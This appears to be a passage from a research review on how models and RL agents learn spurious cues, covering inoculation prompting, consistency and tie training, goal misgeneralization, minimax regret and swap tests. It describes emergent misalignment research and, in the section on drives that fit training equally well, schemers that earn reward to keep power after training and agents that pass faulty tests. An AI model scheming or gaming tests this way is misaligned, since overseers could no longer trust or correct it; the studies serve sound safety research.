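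Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of inoculation on a coarse cue, in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this link. Training with instructions to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance greatly improved test accuracy, and the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the biased data. Instructions that named an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, worked much less well.

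The method requires knowing the unwanted cue and finding the right words for it. In an experiment on sycophancy, an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was right lost much of its effect when Wichers and colleagues changed "behave" to "respond". They recommend choosing the instruction that, before training, most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. The correlation between this initial strength and the instruction's later success was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, but only 0.57 to 0.69 in three other cases.

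Results conflict on whether inoculation prompting works when the prompt can't produce the behaviour at all. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, no instruction made the model cheat on coding problems before fine-tuning, yet the instructions still reduced the cheating it learned. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied three such cases, including a cipher the model didn't know and hate speech it refused to write. Inoculation prompting was among the least effective methods they compared.

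Their alternative replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of added weights. They train this adapter to produce the unwanted behaviour, keep it fixed while a second adapter learns from the mixed data, and then discard the first. This worked in all three cases. Across nine experiments, it also gave the best observed trade-offs between keeping the wanted behaviour and suppressing the unwanted one, but the confidence intervals were too wide to establish the size of the improvement.

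### Behaviour that returns with the context

Inoculation can leave in place unwanted behaviour that some contexts still bring out. Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful answer also behaves badly on unrelated topics. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad advice that followed the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The finished 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without any instruction and 48.1% of the time when the training instruction was restored.

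Milder prompts can have the same effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to inoculate models against adopting Hitler's persona. The persona returned almost every time they repeated the instruction, and often when they told the models never to adopt unexpected characters.

The wording of a prompt is a poor guide to its effect. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal state just before answering with its average state during training. For misalignment, the similarity between these states correlated strongly with how much a prompt brought the behaviour back (rank correlation 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one). Similarity between the prompts' texts correlated less strongly (0.67 and 0.51). In an experiment on capital letters, text similarity was slightly misleading,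 with a correlation of about −0.2, compared with 0.9 for the internal states. These results come from one model family, and the correlations don't show that the similar state causes the behaviour.

A model can learn such a condition without any inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, the model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions. But 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip, as were 4.3% when a user asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry. The topic perfectly predicted harm in the training data, and the model applied this link well beyond recipes.

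Like the refund assistant that switched rules by channel, these models can look sound on average, and mixing in harmless data may make the problem harder to notice. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations. Its misalignment on standard questions stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When the questions asked for answers formatted like code, misalignment reached 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

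### Blocking a cue that nobody has named

Inoculation prompting needs someone to describe the unwanted behaviour. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the need for a description. They fine-tune the model once in the ordinary way and find the main direction in which each set of weights moved. They then discard the result and train again, removing the part of every update that lies along that direction. This leaves intact whatever the pretrained model already represented along it.

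In a model trained on insecure code, the method removed all measured misalignment and kept 98% of task performance. In a model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. Training on financial advice from a right-leaning online community had shifted a model's answers to the right on unrelated political topics, and the method more than halved this shift.

The method assumes that training pushes the unwanted factor harder and more uniformly than the task. A malicious persona behind every example fits this assumption well, since the task varies from one example to the next. If the task dominates, the main direction could belong to the task, and blocking it would remove what the developer wanted to teach. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the direction before blocking it, which reintroduces human judgement.

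### Training a model to ignore a hint

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a known coarse cue, usually a hint in the prompt such as "I believe the answer is B". *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One method matches the model's written answers, two match its internal activations or attention patterns, and the fourth uses rewards to match how often the model picks the hinted option. The training set had 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a hint.

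All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often. On Gemma, two of them removed at least three quarters of this behaviour and the other two removed about half. But the models also followed correct hints less often. The researchers tested this by taking questions that a model got wrong by itself and adding a hint at either the right answer or a different wrong answer. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint on more than half of the questions. After training, both rates had fallen by about the same amount, and the drop for correct hints minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −0.02 to +0.07 across the methods.

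Gupta and colleagues then tried training targets that depended on whether the hint was correct. In one version, they kept the model's answer if it was correct, replaced a wrong answer if the hint was correct, and dropped the remaining examples. This mostly weakened the effect overall. On Gemma, the influence of correct hints still fell 1.06 times as much as the influence of wrong hints.

The result is less surprising given how rarely the hints were right. They named the correct answer in 239 of the 1,213 training questions, or about 20%, which is no better than a random pick among four options, so a model that learned to ignore them had judged their reliability correctly. To do better, it would have to judge from the question itself whether a hint was plausible, on questions it couldn't answer unaided. The loss matters in use because a user who suggests an answer may well be right more than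 20% of the time.

How well the models learned to ignore hints also depended on where the hint appeared. When the researchers moved the hint to the end of the prompt, the two methods that match internal activity removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence. This doesn't seem to be because hints at the end are stronger. Among hints that the original Llama followed about equally often in either place, matching activations removed 82% of the influence when the hint came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them. Placing training hints in several positions improved the results for hints at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the effect for hints that came first.

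The models still used their internal route from hint to answer. The researchers reset a few attention heads, components that pass information between words, to the values they have without a hint. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining errors due to hints, while resetting randomly chosen heads corrected at most 12%. Both models are small and answered without written reasoning, so larger models that reason at length might behave differently. Only 14 of the 27 predictions the researchers had written down in advance held, but these included the prediction that correct hints would lose influence under every method.

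Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that consistency training can worsen misbehavior. They applied seven methods to 108 models they had first trained to misbehave. The effect was close to neutral for models that had learned the link between ambiance and restaurant ratings. Sycophancy usually increased, with only 12% to 42% of runs reducing it, depending on the method.

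Gupta and colleagues began with ordinary assistants, whose answers without a hint were a reasonable training target, whereas Africa and Mani began with models whose answers contained the fault even before training. A model that follows a coarse cue in every version of a question already gives consistent answers, so training for agreement does not penalize it for following the cue.

### Training on ties

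Tie training also teaches a model to ignore a coarse cue, but it uses pairs of responses. In preference training, a developer shows the model two responses to a prompt and trains it to favour the better one. Longer or more flattering responses may win more often, so the model can learn to favour length or flattery. In tie training, the developer adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in such features and picks the winner of each pair at random.

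Random labels might be expected to teach nothing, but they push the model towards indifference. Let m be the margin by which the model favours response A over response B. With each response winning half the time, the average loss on the pair is

−½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

This is smallest at m = 0. Suppose the model favours the more flattering response by a margin of 4. Training strengthens that preference with a force of about 0.02 when the label agrees and weakens it with a force of about 0.98 when the label disagrees, so the preference shrinks until the margin is zero. A feature on which the two responses are equal doesn't contribute to the margin, so training on the pair doesn't change that feature's weight.

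In the first experiments with the method, a small neural network trained on ordinary preferences had an accuracy of about 25% when the researchers reversed the correlations in the test data. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs made no difference. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to around 70% once the training set reached 32,000 pairs.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the better choice, but irrelevant details such as the street number correlated with it at 0.99 in training. The table shows accuracy on test data that kept, removed or reversed this correlation.

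| Training data | Kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ greatly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models in the last two rows had the same amount of training data, so extra training can't explain the ten-point difference between them on the reversed test. A model that still relies somewhat on the irrelevant details should do worst when the correlation reverses, yet the model in the last row scores 87% there and 83% with the correlation removed. This may be because the test sets differ in difficulty.

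Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie has no effect if the model already has no preference between the tied responses, and that a few ties can increase reliance on the irrelevant features. They recommend choosing the ties on which the model has the strongest preference. In a new version of the hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a task where the safer response usually contained more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

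A simpler but incomplete remedy would be to balance the preference data so that winning responses are, on average, neither longer nor more flattering than losing ones. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that a style feature can still gain weight if it correlates with content across the pairs. Ties prevent this too, because the tied responses don't differ in content, so style has nothing to correlate with.

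Developers could also write pairs in which the better response is the less flattering one. Each such pair corrects the model more strongly than a tie does, but only for a feature that someone has thought of, and too many such pairs could make the model avoid that feature. Ties can reduce reliance on features nobody has listed, if some of the tied responses happen to differ in them. Ties also stop reducing the model's preference for a feature once that preference reaches zero.

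The proofs behind the method assume that the model scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features and that training changes the weights only slightly. The language model experiments used one small model and data with artificial correlations. Moya and colleagues could construct their ties exactly, for instance by deleting every emoji from a response, but they leave open how to build reliable ties from natural data.

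That gap is serious because a biased judge would produce biased ties. Suppose a judge treats 100 extra words as worth one point of quality. The judge will rate a short answer as equal to one that is 100 words longer and a point worse. A model trained to be indifferent between the two learns to trade quality for length at the same rate.

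## Agents trained by reward: one wrong goal or a mixture of drives

The models discussed so far give one answer to each input, whereas an agent takes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to reward more likely. An agent that relies on a coarse cue may use the skills it learned in training to reach the wrong place, so asking which cue it uses amounts to asking what its goal is.

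Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish capability failure, in which an agent stops acting sensibly after a shift, from goal misgeneralization, in which it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the intended reward. Their formal test compares how probable the agent's path is for a system pursuing some reward and for one following an arbitrary fixed policy. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation is impractical in large environments, so researchers usually infer the goal from behaviour.

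### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple platform game with automatically generated levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the far right end of every training level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same behavior. They then moved the coin to random places. The trained agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

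Counting collected coins can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The agent may have done slightly better only because it was skilled at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than because it was partly aiming for the coin.

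Langosco and colleagues used a stricter baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agent that had only seen the coin at the end hit it slightly more often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced it a little.

The agent went for the coin much more often when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, which created a few cases where the cues conflicted. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to collect coins in the rest of the level too.

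The original agent's goal is harder to identify. "Move right" and "reach the end wall" both fit its behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times. But the agent's critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that acts, had learned a different proxy for the same reward. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it.

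### The maze agent

There are two main interpretations of what agents trained by reward learn. The single-goal interpretation is that training gives the agent one proxy goal, such as "go to the right", which it pursues everywhere. The mixture interpretation is that training gives the agent several drives, and different situations trigger them to different degrees. Shard theory is a version of the mixture interpretation.

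Much of the evidence comes from an agent trained to find cheese in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a larger region around the corner. These agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner often missed the cheese. This counts against a simple version of the single-goal reading, in which training selects a goal that earns full reward and the network's biases only decide between goals that do, because going to the corner did not earn full reward in these mazes.

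Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent trained in mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 squares. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, as long as the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner split at some point. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them. In many of the others it went to the corner, and in some it went to neither.

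The choice was partly predictable. Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the split to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese

The regression predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would, so it made over a third fewer errors. The results were mostly similar for over a dozen other agents trained with the cheese placed in different regions.

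The network also represented the cheese's location. In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were active at that location. When Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, although it sometimes didn't go there, just as it sometimes didn't go to real cheese.

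The two readings predict different responses to a change in the maze:

| Change to the maze | Single goal of reaching the corner | Separate drives towards corner and cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese moves closer to the agent | No effect | Agent goes to the cheese more often |
| Cheese moves away from the corner | No effect | Agent goes to the cheese less often |
| Straight-line distance to the cheese shrinks, steps stay the same | No effect | Agent goes to the cheese more often |
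| Cheese disappears | Agent goes to the corner | Agent goes to the corner |

The results fit the right-hand column much better. Straight-line distance predicted the agent's choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. This is evidence against a version of the single-goal reading in which the agent values both cheese and corner and discounts whatever takes longer to reach, because such an agent should respond to the number of steps. The evidence is limited, because straight-line distance and the number of steps usually rise and fall together.

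A sufficiently complicated goal could fit any pattern of choices, so the dispute is partly about which description predicts new cases with the fewest assumptions. By that standard, describing this agent as having two drives that depend on distance works better than any simple goal anyone has proposed. But the agent is a small network, and a more capable one trained on the same mazes might simply learn to find the cheese.

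### Coherent preferences from several sources

A mixture of drives can still produce orderly preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents were trained on one goal and 96 on two in sequence. The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

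Training did not require consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, but a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs. These scores are similar to the strength ratings of text features in the fine-tuning experiments.

Brown and Young could model each score as a sum of values for the object's features, learned at different stages of training, so a single scale of scores may not reflect a single goal. In their model, each training stage raises the value of the goal object to a fixed target by adding to the values of its features. The table applies this model to an agent that learns to reach a red diamond and then a red cross, assuming that the target is 1, all values start at zero and all features are equally easy to learn.

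| Feature | After the red diamond | After the red cross as well | Red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the second stage begins, the agent already values the red cross at 0.5 because it is red. Training adds only the remaining 0.5, split between "red" and "cross". This agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, although its latest training rewarded only crosses.

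The trained agents showed each part of this pattern. Values from the first stage persisted, and the repeated feature gained value and held back the learning of the new one, much as in gradient starvation. Order mattered less than the example suggests, since a version of the model that ignored order predicted the choices almost as well.

In these experiments, shape usually outweighed colour, with crosses the strongest feature and black the weakest. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in another maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The preference evidently depends on the particular shapes, colours and training setup.

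Brown and Young's result is compatible with the maze agent's sensitivity to distance. Each preference they measured is an average over 100 episodes, so an agent that switched targets depending on which was closer could still have a stable average preference. They trained only one type of network, with one random seed per agent. Their sum of feature values might not work for goals that don't divide neatly into features.

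### Searching for levels where the goals diverge

Whether an agent learns one wrong goal or a mixture of drives, it needs training cases in which the intended goal and the proxy require different actions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how common these cases must be and whether a training program can find them by itself.

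They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy falls more than a set amount C short of the best possible return on the true goal. Distinguishing levels are the conflict cases for agents. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, they make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels. The most worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

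Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that ignoring the cheese lowers an agent's return by 0.8 in each distinguishing level and has no effect elsewhere. If 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, the average shortfall is only 0.008, and training may stop before correcting it. If all levels in deployment are distinguishing, the shortfall is 0.8. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when returns range from 0 to 1 and the share of distinguishing levels in training, α, is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, a policy that fully pursues the proxy can fall within that allowance.

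Their alternative minimizes regret in the worst case. The regret of policy π on level θ is the best possible expected return minus the policy's own:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

An adversary, a program that picks levels with high regret, would give only distinguishing levels to the agent that ignores cheese, raising the agent's average loss from 0.008 to 0.8. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the proxy. The proof assumes that the adversary can reach the relevant levels and that the reward is correct there.

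In practice, the adversary works with a limited store of levels:

1. It generates new levels from the ordinary training mix, runs the agent on them without training it, and estimates the regret on each.
2. It keeps the levels with the highest estimates.
3. In other rounds, it draws levels from the store, trains the agent on them and updates their estimates.
4. In a more advanced method, ACCEL, it also makes small random changes to the levels it has just used, estimates the regret on the changed versions and keeps the best candidates.

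The simplest estimate of regret is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level minus its current average. For comparison, the researchers used an "oracle" that calculates the best possible return exactly, which is feasible only in simple environments.

They tested the methods in three grid mazes. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first maze and on a dish in the second. In the third, based on an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned rewards by collecting keys and using them to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so most of the keys were useless.

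Ordinary training succeeded only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of all levels in the corner and chest mazes, and 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some needed less. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

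The simpler adversaries failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, because they seldom found one to store. The methods also failed when there were no such levels to amplify, although ACCEL could still succeed if its random changes could create them.

The other failure came from poor estimates of regret. In the chest maze, an agent rarely opens every chest by chance in a level with only three chests. The highest recorded return is then too low, so the estimated regret is too small and the adversary doesn't select the levels the agent most needs to train on. With the simple estimate, ACCEL did worse in the chest maze than ordinary training.

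The approach has a large practical advantage because developers don't have to name the proxy in advance. But they need a simulator that can produce situations that reveal the proxy, and a reward that remains correct in those situations. Both are easy to provide for a maze but much harder for an agent that handles customers' refunds.

### Drives that fit training equally well

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, extend the question to advanced AI systems. They describe a model's behaviour as the result of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions, such as a tendency to grab trash when trash is in view. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. The outcome also depends on "implicit priors", meaning everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely, such as its simplicity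 or the habits the model acquired in pretraining.

Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that scores its work. Three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum:

- A reward-seeker aims at the reward itself.
- A schemer has some long-term aim and earns reward because that helps it keep its influence after training.
- A kludge combines narrower drives, such as passing tests and getting a high score from the second model.

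A reward-seeker, a schemer and a kludge would all write the same code in training, including code that passes faulty tests, but could behave differently afterwards. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that a reward-seeker would probably keep doing whatever the local incentives favour, while a schemer would try to gain lasting power. A kludge could do almost anything, depending on its parts, and might behave much as it did in training.

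Whenever the reward is flawed, a model with the motivation its developers intended, such as following instructions, earns less than one that exploits the flaws. The intended motivation may still survive, because training doesn't find every behaviour that would earn more reward. Many current models finish training without ever trying some of the available ways to cheat.

In this model, a kludge needs a suitable drive for each kind of task, so a single general motivation has an advantage whenever training introduces something new. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow drive for each may be enough. Whether training produces one goal or a mixture would therefore depend more on the diversity of training than on the size of the network. This prediction is testable, but Mallen and Shlegeris offer no experiment.

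One argument in the post is that schemers are likely because so many different long-term aims lead to scheming. Critics replied that counting possible aims is little use without evidence about which ones neural networks tend to learn. This objection seems right. More generally, when several motivations earn the same reward, predicting which one a model will learn depends on priors that nobody has measured.

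Others pointed out that the model leaves out reflection, in which a capable AI might reason about its own aims and revise them. In a later clarification, Mallen agreed that this was an important omission and that reflection might even be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Mallen also expected motivations to change during deployment as AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another, but kept the central claim that motivations with identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes later.

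### Reinforcement learning as selection among policies

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a simple case of such selection in a language model. They propose that reinforcement learning may change which of its existing policies a model expresses without changing the policies themselves. They first presented the work at an ICLR 2026 workshop as *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*.

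The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model, on 1,500 example answers to multiple-choice questions from two invented characters. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each question. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

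The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. It was rewarded for correct answers, not for using either name. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to zero. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them.

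The effect also appeared when the researchers replaced the artificial labels with two different question sets, and in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In a version with 20 policies and six labels, training on three labels raised accuracy on those three to about 60% and reduced it to zero on the others.

A short calculation shows what selection does when several policies earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues give each policy i a weight wᵢ, proportional to e^(ηᵢ), and an average reward rᵢ. Training changes the weights through

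dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Policies with less than the maximum reward eventually disappear. Among those that earn the maximum, the ones that start with more weight grow faster. Suppose three policies start with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and only the first two earn the reward, which they always do. Solving the equations shows that when the average reward reaches 99%, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.11. A head start of 2 to 1 has grown to 8 to 1, although the reward never favoured one over the other. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to Bayesian updating, which would have left the ratio at 2 to 1, so the priors may matter even more than their comparison implies.

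These experiments show that selection of this kind can happen, but the researchers put the separate policies into the model themselves. It is unknown whether ordinary pretraining produces such clearly separated policies. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that several existing models trained to display a particular fault had also become worse at following instructions and less consistent in their preferences. This damage can produce odd behaviour unrelated to the fault. In the Alice and Bob experiment, accuracy recovered to nearly its original level, which suggests that the model at least largely kept its ability to answer the questions.

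In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with years and fine-tuned a model on a mixture of three policies, which answered questions up to 2024 (80% of examples), 2025 (15%) or 2026 (5%) and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions rewarded the 2025 and 2026 policies equally, but the 2025 policy rose to 81%. It could have reached only 75% if the two had kept their initial ratio of 3 to 1, so its initial advantage may have grown as the equations predict. Training on 2026 questions then raised the 2026 policy to 96%. Each round fixed the refusals for the year it covered, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

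## Tests of finished models: recognizing a cue and acting on it

The shop's refund assistant might correctly report what the delivery record shows every time it is asked, yet still decide refunds by the customer's tone. A test that only checks whether the model can read the precise cue would miss this. Several studies from 2026 therefore measure separately whether a model recognizes a cue and whether the cue changes its answers.

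### Exchanging two track records

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) constructed 500 scenarios in which sources disagree. In one, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. One observer was right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. In separate requests, the researchers asked a model which observer had the better record and which location the evidence supported better. They then swapped the two track records, left everything else unchanged and asked again.

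The swap effect is the change in the model's choices, in percentage points:

swap effect = P(lower cabinet | its source has the better record) − P(lower cabinet | the other source has it)

A model that always sides with the better source has a swap effect of 100, and one that ignores the records has an effect of 0. The table gives results for seven of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last two columns, from related tests, show how much more often a model chose a claim when the claim described a later event and when it came first in the text. For text order, a negative number means the model favoured the claim it read last.

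| Model | Recognizes the better source | Swap effect | Effect of later event | Effect of coming first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

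All seven models recognized the better source almost every time, but their swap effects ranged from 0 to 100. Text order, which is unrelated to the binder's location, changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, while the track records changed them by less than one. That model's swap effect stayed at 0.7 when the researchers counted only scenarios in which it had identified the better source both times.

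Despite the 99% figure, Qwen3.5-27B did not fully understand the records. When both sources had equally good records, it never recognized the tie, and it could state both exact counts in only 54.5% of cases. GPT-6 Sol recognized 99% of ties.

A swap effect of zero can be reasonable. If every level of reliability is equally likely beforehand, the track records imply that the better source's next report has an 80% chance of being right and the other source's has a 50% chance, which gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the better source. But each scenario also includes a trusted record of where the binder was two hours before the reported events. A judge who thinks binders move less than one time in five should choose that earlier location whichever source is better. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat neither answer as wrong and measure only how the choices change.

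Some of the gap between 0 and 100 may come from reasoning at the time of the answer, since the Qwen models answered without written reasoning, while the commercial models ran with their providers' own settings.

Effect sizes also depend on the scenario. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models treated two reports differently when they came from separate observations instead of a shared one. The difference changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.7 points in one set of scenarios and 42.3 in another. GPT-5.4's swap effect rose from 6.3 in the controlled scenarios to 16.2 in scenarios with more natural wording. The shop would therefore need to run a swap test on its own kind of refund request.

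### Restating facts and adding a rule

The researchers then tried to make three Qwen models use the track records by inserting text directly before the final question. This text contained no new evidence. The table shows the results for the two larger models on all 500 scenarios. It gives the size of the order effect, regardless of direction.

| Text added before the question | Swap effect, Qwen3.5-27B | Swap effect, Qwen3.6-27B | Order effect, Qwen3.5-27B | Order effect, Qwen3.6-27B |
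|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 | 41.8 | 26.7 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Relevant facts restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| The same facts in a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Ledger and a weighting rule | 64.4 | 65.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Restating the facts led the models to use the track records, although they could already rank the sources. The restatement's position may explain part of this gain, because it came just before the question and both models favoured what they read last. Arranging the facts in a ledger added little to the swap effect.

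The largest gain came from the rule, an instruction to consider each source's reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. The rule named the cue being tested, though it didn't indicate which answer to choose, so the result shows that these models can use track records when told to. It provides little evidence about what they would do without the instruction.

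The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a swap effect below 1 in every version, even though it picked out the better source about 86% of the time. The rule did increase its response to whether reports came from separate observations, from 36.2 points with the ledger alone to 58.2 with the rule.

In scenarios where a trusted record settled the dispute, all three models answered correctly every time, whatever text the researchers added. A developer who measured only accuracy on questions with a known answer would have seen no difference between the versions, even where the swap effect differed by more than 60 points.

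### A second lens inside the model

In Brunswik's lens model, a judge goes from cues to judgment in a single step. *Represented but misread*, by Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam, splits this step into two lenses for language models. In the first, the language model encodes a text's cues in its internal state, and in the second, it reads an answer out of that state.

Laubrock measured the first lens with linear probes that used the network's activations to predict the truth, such as whether an AI wrote a text. Laubrock fitted each probe on some texts and tested it on others.

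To compare probes with the models' own answers, Laubrock used sensitivity, or d′, from signal detection theory:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts this probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives about 1, and an AUC of 0.24 gives about −1. A general tendency to answer "human" lowers all scores equally and leaves d′ unchanged, so a negative d′ means that the model tends to give human texts higher "AI" scores than AI texts.

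The study tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and the assistants that developers had made from them by post-training (the training that follows pretraining). The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The median d′ of the probes was 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' own answers was mostly close to zero and sometimes well below it. Qwen3 8B, for example, scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments after post-training.

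Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). d′ fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. The average fall was similar across three wordings of the prompt, but d′ fell with every wording in only 8 combinations. The models often gave the same answer to nearly every text, so these figures describe how strongly they leaned towards "AI", not how many texts they labelled correctly.

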